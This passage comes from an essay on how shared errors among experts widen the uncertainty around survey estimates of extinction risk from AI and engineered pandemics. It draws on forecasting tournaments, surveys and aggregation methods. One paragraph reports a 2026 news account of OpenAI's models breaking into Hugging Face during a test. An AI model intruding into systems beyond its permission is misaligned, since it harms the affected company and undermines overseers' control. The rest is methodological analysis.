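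The evidence for that suggestion is thin. The strongest relevant correlation is −0.30, between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing that people can always turn AI off, so familiarity accounts for about 9% of the variation in that belief. People may also read about AI risk because they are already worried about it. Field had respondents read a short text, chosen at random from three warnings and an ordinary news article, and their opinions barely changed. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from one Cambridge fellowship, which also supported the study. Their average scores on the nine belief questions are all multiples of one-seventh, so it seems that only seven of them answered those questions.

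A flaw in the safety literature can't directly distort the estimates of researchers who haven't read it. But if that literature contains a sound and important argument for higher risk, hundreds of researchers who haven't read it will all give estimates that are too low for the same reason. Suppose the argument from instrumental convergence should add 1 to the log-odds of a catastrophe. Safety researchers all add 2, while machine-learning researchers, who have never considered it, add nothing. The two groups are then wrong by the same amount in opposite directions, so averaging their log-odds with equal weight cancels the errors. If the argument is worthless, however, the machine-learning researchers were right to add nothing, and averaging makes their estimate worse. Combining a group that has read an argument with one that hasn't is a good hedge when nobody knows how strong the argument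 is, but it doesn't guarantee a better estimate.

Almost all of the forecasters also work outside the leading AI companies, where people probably have the most private information about AI because they see systems before the public does. Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey probably underrepresents these people, because AI Impacts finds its respondents through published papers and the companies now publish less. Choosing people for their expertise in AI risk doesn't solve this. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a panel of 272 experts, nearly all with at least two years of work on AI risk. Only 4% of those who gave an employer worked at a frontier AI company, and 79% of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe.

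Forecasters also see the same public events at the same time. The rise from 5% to 10% between the last two AI Impacts surveys came after a year in which all the respondents had watched the same products improve. Anyone who answers a survey now will also have followed the events of summer 2026. *Bloomberg* (2026), Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, describes how OpenAI's models broke into the company Hugging Face during a test, and how the head of a safety team at Anthropic then publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The break-in is real evidence, but if a hundred people raise their estimates because of it, they have all responded to the same event, and some may also have adopted the 10% figure.

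### Where pandemic estimates come from

Nobody seems to have asked biosecurity experts whom they follow. But there are few published estimates of the risk of extinction from an engineered pandemic, and some can be traced to their sources.

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute ran one of the earliest surveys, an informal questionnaire they handed out at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008. The median estimates of the probability of human extinction before 2100 were 2% from an engineered pandemic, 0.05% from a natural one and 5% from superintelligent AI. The respondents had all come to hear the same talks, and most of them could not have been specialists in every risk on the list. Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers not to take the numbers too seriously.

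Nine years later, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, of the same institute, published *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017). To judge whether preventing such a disaster was worth the money, they estimated its probability in three ways. The first reused the answer from the 2008 questionnaire. The second combined other researchers' estimates of how often dangerous laboratory work might cause a pandemic with a guess about how many such pandemics would kill everyone. The third extrapolated from the death tolls of past wars and terrorist attacks to far larger ones. The last two gave much lower risks than the first.

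Someone collecting estimates from the literature could easily count the 2008 median twice, once as a survey result and once as the first of the 2017 paper's three methods, although both come from the same questionnaires. The other two methods use different evidence, so the 2017 paper does add to the survey. But each relies on a separate guess about how a terrible pandemic would lead to extinction, and there are no past cases to base that guess on.

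Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) gives the best-known figures. Ord, another member of the institute, put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 from unaligned AI. He presents these as his own judgments after weighing the evidence. His 1 in 30 is close to the 2% of 2008, and he worked alongside the people who produced that figure. He could have reached his estimate from the evidence he discusses at length, which includes laboratory accidents, weapons programmes and the falling cost of biotechnology. Outsiders can't tell how much the earlier figure influenced him, and perhaps he can't either. His numbers have since become a starting point for many readers, including people who later answer surveys.

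#### A short record that everyone shares

Everyone who estimates pandemic risk works from the same few events, none of which came close to ending humanity. The natural pandemics include the Black Death and the 1918 influenza. The accidents are the 1978 smallpox death in Birmingham, the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk and the 1977 influenza, which probably came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. For deliberate attacks, forecasters discuss the Soviet weapons programme and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried and failed to use biological weapons before turning to nerve gas.

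A record like this can't narrow the range of reasonable estimates much. If the chance of a human-caused pandemic that kills over 100,000 people is 0.3% a year, the probability of a century without one is 74%, compared with 37% if the chance is 1% a year. An uneventful century would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower rate, and any luck involved would push everyone's estimate in the same direction.

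The experts also share uncertainty about what the historical record contains, so they can make the same error without ever having spoken to each other. If investigators proved that COVID-19 began in a laboratory, the last hundred years would contain at least one very large pandemic caused by people, and almost everyone who uses history as a guide would have to raise their estimate. They would lower it if investigators proved the opposite.

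#### What experts can't tell each other

Some of the most relevant evidence is secret or hard to get. Governments classify intelligence about weapons programmes, and biologists who see how a pathogen might become more dangerous may decide not to write it down. In December 2011 a US advisory board asked two research teams to leave out details of how they had made bird flu spread between ferrets. The board changed its mind a few months later, after reviewing revised papers, but the episode showed how much people in the field worry about publishing instructions for making a dangerous pathogen.

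Secrecy can both raise and lower n\*. A person with a security clearance may know things that no other respondent does, so their errors may be less like everyone else's. But secrecy also leaves everyone without access dependent on the same public cases. When an insider says the danger is greater than it looks, other experts can't check the reasons and must either trust or ignore the insider. If many trust the same insider, their deference is the hardest kind to correct. AI researchers have a milder version of this problem with unreleased models.

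AI and pandemic risk forecasters probably also borrow some of their views from each other's fields. Portfolio reports that roughly 70% of the AI researchers in the 2024 survey thought the possibility of AI helping dangerous groups get powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, was cause for substantial or extreme concern. Few AI researchers know much virology, so their view of this danger presumably comes from biosecurity experts or the press. Biosecurity experts likewise rely on others for their view of what AI will soon be able to do.

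#### Experts on AI-enabled biological risk

For its 2025 survey, *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The experts' median estimate for a human-caused pandemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3% a year. They thought this would rise to 1.5% if a language model could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, and that good safeguards could bring it most of the way back down.

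These are separate answers from named groups of specialists, and they are a better source than a conference questionnaire. But most of the experts expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, while tests around the time of the survey suggested that one of OpenAI's models already had. Dozens of people had made the same mistake of predicting too late a date, on the part of the question outside their own field. Their 0.3% estimate assumed that no such model existed, so by their own reasoning the higher figure applied.

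### A tournament that covered both risks

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, described in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023), allows a comparison of AI and pandemic risk forecasts. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated dozens of risks and related quantities. They first answered alone, then discussed the questions in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They could revise their estimates along the way, and the organisers paid for accuracy and for persuasive explanations.

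The table shows median estimates for the years up to 2100. Catastrophe means that over 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people remain. Domain experts specialise in the risk in question. The last column, calculated from the medians, divides the domain experts' odds by the superforecasters'.

| Risk | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio of odds |
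|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.1% | 12% | 6 |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Engineered-pathogen catastrophe | 0.8% | 3% | 4 |
| Engineered-pathogen extinction | 0.01% | 1% | 101 |

The experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters for every outcome listed, but the main disagreement was different for AI and engineered pathogens. For AI, each group's probability of extinction is between a sixth and a quarter of its probability of catastrophe, so most of the disagreement is about whether a catastrophe happens at all. For engineered pathogens, the groups were fairly close on the chance of a catastrophe but disagreed about whether it would kill nearly everyone. The experts' probability of extinction is a third of their probability of catastrophe, while the superforecasters' is one eightieth.

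Dividing one median by another is crude, because the median forecaster on one list may be far from the median on the other. Still, this is roughly what one would expect if the historical record keeps pandemic forecasters' estimates close together. Both groups can reason from past pandemics that killed a noticeable share of humanity. There is no record of how often such an event goes on to kill everyone, and on that question the groups' different assumptions led to estimates a hundredfold apart.

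The tournament also provides one of the few figures on social overlap. About 42% of the experts said they had attended a meetup of the effective altruism community, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts came from several fields, so this community connects AI forecasters with pandemic forecasters as well as with each other, though attending a meetup doesn't mean accepting anyone's arguments. The superforecasters share habits that could also cause errors, such as starting from how often similar events have happened. That habit has served them well on questions about elections and wars, but it could lead them all to underestimate the risk of something that has never happened.

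Months of argument brought the experts and superforecasters only slightly closer together. This counts against the crudest claim about deference, that forecasters simply adopt whatever their teammates say. But forecasters within each group may still not be independent of one another. If most experts started with the same background assumptions, and most superforecasters started with a different set, discussion could have left both sets intact.

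By 2025 some of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute checked the forecasts against them. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters' median date for an AI system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035 and the domain experts' was 2030, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters were further off, but both groups predicted too late a date, so averaging their forecasts would not have removed the error. The biologists made the same kind of mistake about AI and virology.

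A few questions about AI benchmarks can't show who is right about extinction, because faster progress might mean more danger but might also bring better defences.

### What is documented and what is only inferred

Many forum users said they deferred to Cotra, reviewers assigned their own probabilities to Carlsmith's premises, and one of the 2017 pandemic estimates took its probability from the 2008 questionnaire. Most of Field's respondents were barely familiar with the concept of instrumental convergence, and several groups of forecasters all underestimated AI progress.

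We can reasonably infer, but have not shown, that these links make people's estimates of extinction risk wrong in the same direction. Nobody has compared forecasters who followed Cotra with forecasters who didn't to see whether their errors are more alike, and for extinction nobody could, because there are no resolved cases. The claim that Ord relied on the 2008 figure is a guess from dates and addresses. The idea that machine-learning researchers share a blind spot is also a guess, and it assumes that the literature they haven't read contains something worth knowing. None of these studies measures an error correlation. They give reasons to set ρ above zero within each community, and probably lower between communities, but they don't show whether its value in the formula for n\* should be, say, 0.3 or 0.7.

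## How uncertain should a catastrophe estimate be when shared error cannot be seen?

Knowing which experts read and follow one another gives reasons to set ρ, the correlation between their errors, above zero. The higher ρ is, the wider the interval around a survey's answer should be. Analysts can't measure ρ from the answers alone, because the catastrophe hasn't happened and there is no outcome to compare them with. They can estimate it indirectly in several ways, but all of these rest on assumptions that nobody can check for extinction.

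### Why one question can't reveal ρ

Each expert's error has a shared part, with variance ρσ², and a private part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². An organiser can calculate how far each answer lies from the group's mean. The shared part is in every answer and also in the mean, so it drops out of these differences. The variance of the answers therefore estimates only

σ²(1 − ρ)

and the data give no way to separate σ² from ρ. Suppose the answers have a variance of 4 in log-odds. The errors could have σ² = 4 and ρ = 0, or σ² = 5.7 and ρ = 0.3, or σ² = 40 and ρ = 0.9. All three predict a histogram of the same shape and width. They differ only in how far its centre is likely to be from the right answer, which is exactly what the organiser doesn't know. More respondents make the histogram smoother and the estimate of 4 more precise, but they don't help to choose between the three.

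Asking experts about more unresolved questions doesn't reveal whether they share errors. If two experts' estimates rise and fall together across twenty risks, the experts may share errors, or they may both be able to tell large risks from small ones.

In the 2022 existential risk tournament, the superforecasters' and domain experts' medians for AI extinction were 2.1 apart in log-odds, so at least one of them differs from the ideal judge's estimate by 1.05 or more, a factor of almost 3 in odds. For extinction from an engineered pathogen, at least one is off by a factor of 10 or more. Chance probably explains some of each gap, since each field had only a small group of experts. These figures are also minimums, because the gap between the groups doesn't show whether both are too low or both too high.

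### How much one assumed number matters

In this illustrative survey, 2,778 people give answers centred on 5%, with a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds. Assume normal errors and equicorrelation, and a decision maker with no other information. If s is the standard deviation of the answers, the 95% interval for the ideal judge's log-odds is

mean ± 1.96 × √[s²ρ/(1 − ρ) + s²/n]

The first term under the root is the variance of the shared error, and the second is the variance left from the private errors after averaging. The table converts the results back to probabilities and adds a panel of 44 people with the same centre and spread.

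| Assumed ρ | Standard deviation of shared error | Interval from 2,778 people | Interval from 44 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.7% to 5.4% | 2.8% to 8.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 3.4% to 7.3% | 2.5% to 9.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 1.4% to 16% | 1.2% to 18% |
| 0.3 | 1.31 | 0.4% to 41% | 0.4% to 42% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.1% to 73% | 0.1% to 73% |

Both ρ and the spread are assumptions. A spread of 2 would put the middle 90% of answers between 0.2% and 59%, fairly close to the 0% to 70% in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The real spread in log-odds can't be calculated because some of those researchers answered 0%. The table shows how sensitive the interval is, but it doesn't measure the uncertainty in the real survey's result.

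At ρ = 0, the large survey's interval is much narrower than the panel's. From ρ = 0.1 upward, the two intervals are nearly the same, and the choice of ρ affects them far more than the survey's additional 2,734 people do. Increasing ρ from 0.1 to 0.3 raises the upper end from 16% to 41%, and an analyst could not rule out either value of ρ from the survey answers.

### Related questions that have resolved

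Many people who estimate extinction risk also forecast nearer-term events, so an analyst could measure ρ on those forecasts and assume it is similar for extinction. The best source for this is the tournament, which included many short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes how participants did on the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve.

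Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall, and they tended to be wrong in the same direction. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the AI outcomes that occurred. The first three rows cover standard tests of language models.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
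| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

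These results show that two groups with different backgrounds and long-standing disagreements can still share an error. But combining forecasts did remove a lot of the error specific to individual forecasters, as the median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation of the participants' accuracy scores.

Thirty-eight questions are too few to measure ρ well, even with 169 participants, because each question provides only one example of the shared error. In an illustrative calculation that assumes a very large group and unrelated questions, a measured ρ of 0.3 from 38 questions would be compatible with a true value from 0.22 to 0.42. If only the four AI questions are relevant, that range widens to 0.13 to 0.78. For the survey centred on 5%, a ρ of 0.13 gives an interval from 1.1% to 20%, and a ρ of 0.78 gives one that covers nearly every possible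 probability. The four questions may provide fewer than four independent examples, because all four outcomes partly reflect the same unexpectedly fast progress in language models.

A longer list of questions would narrow the estimate of ρ, but ρ may differ between questions about benchmarks and questions about extinction. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that participants agreed significantly more about nearer-term AI outcomes than about AI risks. Their views on risk must therefore depend partly on considerations that no benchmark result tests, such as whether a very capable system would seek power.

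The short-range questions also favored habits that may not help forecast extinction. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Always predicting no change works well on such questions until the first catastrophe happens.

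Participants' short-run accuracy gives little help in deciding whose long-range estimates to trust, because its correlations with their estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. The result could provide more evidence about whose view of AI progress was right, but only from one question.

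### The field's past errors

Another approach is to measure how far off a field's combined forecasts have been, without estimating ρ. In a large group the private errors mostly cancel, so the error of the median is roughly the shared error, which is needed to set the width of the interval.

Forecasters underestimated AI in the tournament, and biosecurity experts did the same on AI and virology, but in the next test forecasters overestimated it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports on 77 forecasters who predicted the result of a randomised trial. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt three basic tasks in molecular biology. Some could use language models and the internet, and the rest only the internet. The median forecaster expected 27% of those with language models to complete all three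 tasks, but 5.2% did. For the internet-only group, the median forecast was 12% and the result was 6.6%. The virologists' median forecasts were the furthest off, at 40% and 30%, but the biosecurity experts' and superforecasters' medians were also too high.

Recent forecasts about AI have missed in both directions. In late 2025 the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems on a programming benchmark in 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, an OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out in a comment there that this was five problems out of 15, so the surprise may have been smaller than it looks. In a separate exercise, the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* found that the combined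 forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on public attention to AI.

A record like this helps in estimating the size of shared errors but gives very little indication of their direction on the next question. In log-odds, the forecast for novices with language models was 1.9 too high, and the programming forecast was 1.1 too low. If a survey's 5% estimate were off by the same amounts, the correct figure would be 0.8% with the first error and 14% with the second. These errors should not be taken as typical, because organisations write more about surprising results than about forecasts that turned out well. To estimate the typical error, an analyst would need every resolved forecast in the field, including the unsurprising ones, and would still have to assume that errors about extinction are of a similar size. They could easily be larger, since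 the trial's forecasters knew roughly how hard the tasks were and had to predict only eight weeks ahead.

Predicting the trial accurately did little to help identify who was right about larger risks. Before seeing the results, the full group gave a median probability of 0.3% for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median among the 15 people who predicted the trial best was 0.18%, a small difference given that the middle half of the full group's answers ran from 0.005% to 1%.

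The follow-up survey also shows why an analyst can't simply apply one survey's value of ρ to another. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after learning the trial's result and seeing each other's forecasts. Their answers about outbreaks fell within a notably narrower range. Parry and colleagues suggest that both the result and the forecasts helped build consensus. The trial's result was new evidence, which can reduce everyone's error, but seeing others' forecasts can reduce disagreement without reducing the shared error.

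Suppose discussion cut the standard deviation of the answers in the survey centred on 5% from 2 to 1 but left the shared error unchanged. An analyst who kept ρ at 0.3 would shrink the interval from 0.4%–41% to 1.4%–16%. The interval should stay the same, because ρ would have risen to 0.63 as the shared error became a larger part of each person's total error. When people talk before answering, assuming a size for the shared error is safer than assuming a correlation.

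### Reasons, stated doubts and analysts' judgments

Surveys can also collect evidence about dependence before any outcome is known, by asking forecasters for their reasons. These can reveal differences between forecasters who give similar numbers. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, analysed 1.7 million words of participants' written reasons for their forecasts. In the panel's fourth survey, forecasters who agreed about the direction of AI's effects often disagreed deeply about why. Some thought that high company valuations and the rush to build data centres were a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in enough revenue to justify them.

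Turning shared reasons into a value of ρ is much harder. Suppose two experts each give five reasons, four shared and one private. ρ is 0.1 if the shared reasons are well-understood facts that contribute only a tenth of each expert's error variance, but 0.9 if they are shaky and contribute nine-tenths. Counting shared citations has the same weakness as counting shared reasons, and it also treats someone who checked a report line by line like someone who read only the abstract. Experts may also leave out what influenced them most, particularly if it was a colleague's estimate.

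Experts' own uncertainty looks like a more promising way to estimate ρ, the correlation between their errors. If experts give honest, well-calibrated ranges along with their central estimates, we can calculate σ², the variance of each expert's error, from the width of a typical range. The variance between experts' central estimates gives σ²(1 − ρ), and dividing this by σ² gives 1 − ρ. Murphy and colleagues found that individual uncertainty and disagreement between experts each made up about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts. Taken at face value, these equal shares give a ratio of 1, so ρ would be zero.

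That would be surprising for people who follow the same news, and Murphy and colleagues don't draw that conclusion. More likely, the experts' ranges were too narrow. If their real error variance was twice what they stated, the same figures would give a ρ of 0.5. Estimating the correlation this way therefore requires knowing how overconfident the experts are, which is also unknown. They are most likely to be overconfident about a shared assumption that none of them thought to question.

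Analysts could also estimate the correlation directly. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared six ways of getting people to judge how strongly variables are related, and asking directly for a correlation was the most accurate. People also found it easier than the other methods, and their answers varied less. Experience with the variables and training in the method both improved the judgments somewhat.

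Those experiments were about dependence between variables, not between experts' errors. Experience with the variables helped in the experiments, but nobody has experience with errors in extinction estimates. An analyst would also have to be unusually precise, because the interval changes so much between correlations of 0.1 and 0.3. Judging many pairs separately can also produce a set of correlations that is mathematically impossible. If expert A's errors have a correlation of 0.9 with B's and 0.9 with C's, the correlation between B's and C's must be at least 0.62. An analyst who puts it at 0.3 because B and C have never met has misjudged at least one of the three correlations. And an analyst who belongs to the same field as the experts will probably leave any assumption they all share off the list of reasons for dependence.

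### Why the full pattern of dependence is out of reach

A single ρ is a simplification, and with enough resolved questions an analyst might hope to learn the real pattern instead. Lin and Chen (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation*, worked out how many that would take. Each of n experts sees one of m possible signals and reports the probability it implies. The analyst sees past reports and outcomes and tries to learn a rule for combining new reports. The rule must be nearly as good as the best possible one, with an average squared difference between the two of at most ε. If the dependence can take any form, the number of resolved questions needed grows at least as fast as

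m^(n − 2) / ε

Each additional expert therefore multiplies the requirement by m. With five possible signals, ten more experts multiply it by almost ten million.

The analyst has to learn what each combination of answers means, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of experts. For example, the event might be likely when experts A and B say "high" and C says "low", because C tends to say "low" only after seeing a certain report, but unlikely when all three say "high". If any pattern is possible, what the analyst learns about one combination may not apply to another. With ten experts who each say "high" or "low", there are 1,024 possible combinations, and with twenty there are about a million.

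The problem is much easier if the experts' signals are independent given the outcome. The best rule then adds up everyone's evidence, and its only unknown is the prior. Lin and Chen prove that the number of questions needed is at most about 1/ε², apart from a logarithmic factor, however many experts there are.

Lin and Chen's lower bound applies to near-perfect rules and the hardest patterns of dependence, so not every useful estimate of dependence needs millions of questions. Under equicorrelation there is only one correlation to estimate, and a few dozen questions give at least a rough idea of it. A model with three clusters has six correlations, one within each cluster and one for each pair of clusters. These models need less data because they rule out most patterns in advance, including some that may be real. Lin and Chen also assume that future questions come from the same distribution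 as past ones. Even for forecasts of ordinary events, several well-known studies they cite had only 24 to 100 questions, and for human extinction there are none.

### What more respondents do to a plausible range

Since the data don't determine one interval, a decision maker may prefer to use a plausible range, meaning all the probabilities they consider serious candidates. The lowest and highest survey answers are not necessarily the right limits for that range.

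The range from the lowest to the highest answer grows with the number of respondents. In the illustrative survey centred on 5% with a spread of 2, the typical lowest and highest answers would be about 0.2% and 53% among 10 people, 0.06% and 81% among 44, and 0.005% and 98% among 2,778. The range widens even if the extra people know nothing new, because a larger group is more likely to include someone very confident, very worried or careless. Among the tournament's 88 superforecasters, the highest probability given for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of exactly zero.

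Even a range that includes every expert's answer can be too narrow. If a flawed argument has raised everyone's odds tenfold, answers that run from 3% to 12% would have run from 0.3% to 1.3% without it. If experts' errors had a correlation of 0.8, about the value for economists' growth forecasts, the right answer would fall outside the range of a ten-person group's answers 46% of the time, and outside that of a 40-person group's answers 29% of the time.

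Some ways of making decisions depend heavily on the ends of the range. Under maxmin expected utility, a decision-maker chooses the option with the best expected result at the least favourable probability in the range. Suppose a government would lose 100 units in a catastrophe and could prevent it with a safeguard that costs 10. A thousand experts from one cluster give answers from 0.5% to 8%, with a mean of 3%. Without the safeguard, the worst expected loss is 8, so a government following the rule would not buy it. Then one more member of the same cluster, who has read the same papers as everyone else, answers 12%. The worst expected loss rises to 12, so the government would buy the safeguard.

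The mean has moved only from 3% to 3.01%, and n\* has hardly changed. Maxmin is a rule for using a range, not for building one, so it isn't the source of the problem. But a decision maker who follows it lets a single respondent change the policy, and inviting more people makes it more likely that one will.

### Four ways to build the range

The next table compares four ways of building a range from the illustrative survey. The third row assumes that the respondents belong to three clusters with averages of 1%, 5% and 20%. The last row assumes a shared error with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds.

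| Range built from | 44 people | 2,778 people |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 0.06% to 81% | 0.005% to 98% |
| The middle 80% of answers | 0.4% to 41% | 0.4% to 41% |
| One estimate per cluster | 1% to 20% | 1% to 20% |
| The average, with an allowance for shared error | 0.7% to 29% | 0.7% to 27% |

Trimming stops the range from widening as more people are surveyed, and it would have kept the single answer of 12% from changing the government's decision. But the trimmed range still measures how much people disagree. If everyone in the field accepts the same bad argument and discussion brings their answers closer together, the range shrinks around the wrong value. Trimming can also exclude the answers of a few well-informed dissenters along with the careless ones.

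Using a trimmed range also implies a value for ρ. In a large survey with normal errors, treating the middle 80% of answers as a 95% interval is equivalent to assuming that ρ is 0.3. The equivalent value is 0.11 for the middle half and 0.41 for the middle 90%. An organiser may choose 80% because it is a round number, without realising that this also sets how much shared error is assumed.

Taking one estimate per cluster comes closest to counting evidence instead of people. Adding a thousand members to an existing cluster makes its average more precise but doesn't widen the range, whereas adding a group that works from different evidence can widen it. It is hard to decide what counts as a cluster. An organiser who splits AI safety researchers into five schools gets a wider range than one who treats them as a single community, and a tiny group with an eccentric theory gets as much influence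 over the range as the whole field of machine learning. Different clusters can also share errors. In the tournament, superforecasters and domain experts would be natural clusters, but a range from one group's median to the other's would have missed the actual cost of hydrogen, the amount of carbon captured and the year of the Olympiad result.

Of the four approaches, only an explicit allowance for shared error can extend the range beyond what anyone answered. The allowance doesn't shrink when people's answers converge, and sample size has only a small effect on it. A decision maker can combine it with clusters by averaging within each cluster and then adding an allowance for errors that all the clusters share. This accounts for both visible differences between clusters and shared errors that may not be visible, but somebody still has to choose the size of the allowance.

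### Is the allowance arbitrary?

Critics can fairly object that no measurement supports an allowance of 1 in log-odds rather than 0.5 or 2. An analyst who wants a catastrophe to look possible can pick a large allowance. With an allowance of 2, the range around 5% runs from 0.1% to 73%. Critics could then reasonably question the value of the survey, because a maxmin decision maker would buy almost any safeguard whatever the experts had answered.

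An organiser who leaves out the allowance for shared error is still choosing a value for it. Publishing 5% with an interval from 4.7% to 5.4%, and letting readers take that interval as the uncertainty about the risk, sets the shared error to zero. No measurement supports zero either, and it is harder to defend than most other values, because the tournament's two groups can't both be close to right about extinction, and when their forecasts about AI and climate technology resolved, both groups had been wrong in the same direction.

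The choice is easier to debate if the analyst works backwards from the decision. The government's safeguard is worth buying if the risk is above 10%. With a large survey centred on 5%, the upper end of the 95% interval reaches 10% when the shared error has a standard deviation of about 0.38, meaning the group's odds are typically off by a factor of about 1.5. The government then doesn't need to know whether the right allowance is 0.5 or 2, because under the maxmin rule it should buy the safeguard in both cases. It only has to judge whether a standard deviation of 0.38 is plausible for experts on an unprecedented event. If the safeguard were so expensive that it was worth buying only above 50%, the standard deviation would have to be about 1.5, a factor of 4.5 in odds, and people could reasonably disagree about whether to allow for that much.

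## How can a survey gather more independent information?

Allowing for shared error makes the interval around a survey's result more realistic but no narrower. To narrow it, an organiser has to find people who make different mistakes, or ask questions that help separate what everyone knows from what only a few people know.

### Choosing whom to ask

Suppose n equally accurate experts belong to equal clusters of m people. Their errors have a correlation of ρw within a cluster and ρb between clusters. Each expert has m − 1 colleagues in the same cluster and n − m in other clusters, so for the plain average

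n\* = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρw + (n − m)ρb]

The next table uses illustrative correlations of 0.8 within clusters and 0.1 between them.

| Who answers | People | n\* |
|---|---|---|
| One person from each of four clusters | 4 | 3.1 |
| 25 from each of four clusters | 100 | 3.6 |
| The same 100, plus 25 spread over the four clusters | 125 | 3.6 |
| The same 100, plus 25 in one of the four clusters | 125 | 3.4 |
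| 25 from each of five clusters | 125 | 4.1 |
| One person from each of 100 clusters | 100 | 9.2 |

Adding 25 respondents as a fifth cluster raises n\* from 3.6 to 4.1. Spreading them over the four existing clusters raises it by less than 0.01. Putting them all in one existing cluster lowers it, because that cluster's shared error then has twice the weight of any other's in the plain average.

Four people from different clusters provide as much information as 3.1 independent experts, and adding 96 more people raises that figure by only about 0.5. An organiser with a fixed budget might therefore learn more by questioning a few people from each of many groups at length than by sending a short form to thousands of people.

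A new group helps much less if it resembles the existing ones. With a correlation of 0.5 between clusters, adding a fifth cluster raises n\* only from 1.73 to 1.78. Recruiting in another country adds little if the experts there have read the same reports. For AI risk, people who work at the leading companies might be a more promising group, because they see evidence that others don't and existing surveys reach them poorly.

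But a more distant group may also be less accurate. In the example, if the fifth cluster's errors are typically a third larger than everyone else's, adding it doesn't improve the plain average. If they are twice as large, n\* (measured against the original experts) falls from 3.6 to 2.7. The best weighting would then give the fifth cluster about 2% of the total, instead of the 20% it gets in a plain average.

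In *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, people judged how strongly pairs of variables were related. Averaging several people's judgments helped, and it helped most when the average included only people who did particularly well individually. Nobody can identify those people for extinction forecasts, so an organiser has to judge whether a new group knows enough to be worth including.

### Asking people to predict the average answer

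An organiser can also get more information from the same respondents by asking them to predict everyone else's answers. In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, Palley and Soll (2019) use these predictions to separate shared evidence from private evidence, a method they call pivoting.

Consider again 100 people who share nine observations and have one private observation each. On an arbitrary scale, the shared observations average 10 and the private ones average 4. Each person reports the average of their own ten observations, so the average answer is

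0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4

Now the organiser asks each person to predict the average of the others' answers. Everyone knows that the shared observations make up nine-tenths of each answer. They don't know the others' private observations, so they use their own best estimate of the quantity in their place. Those estimates average 9.4, and the average prediction is therefore

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 9.4 = 9.94

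An organiser who knows only that nine-tenths of each person's evidence is shared can work backwards from these two numbers without seeing any of the observations. The shared observations must average (9.94 − 0.1 × 9.4) / 0.9 = 10, so the private ones must average (9.4 − 0.9 × 10) / 0.1 = 4. Giving all 109 observations equal weight produces an estimate of (9 × 10 + 100 × 4) / 109, or about 4.5, which is less than half the plain average.

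The method works because people expect others' estimates to be close to what the shared evidence supports. If the actual average is lower than they predicted, private evidence must be lowering it, and the combined estimate should be lower still.

The calculation is very sensitive to the proportion of evidence that is private. For a large group, the full correction is the difference between the average answer and the average prediction, divided by that proportion. Here the difference is −0.54, and dividing by 0.1 moves the estimate from 9.4 to 4.0, close to the 4.5 above. An organiser who thought the proportion was 0.05 would get −1.4, and one who thought it was 0.2 would get 6.7. An organiser could in principle estimate the proportion from the responses, since with a proportion of 0.1, someone whose answer is 1 higher should predict an average 0.1 higher, but people's predictions are probably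 too rough to show such a small effect reliably.

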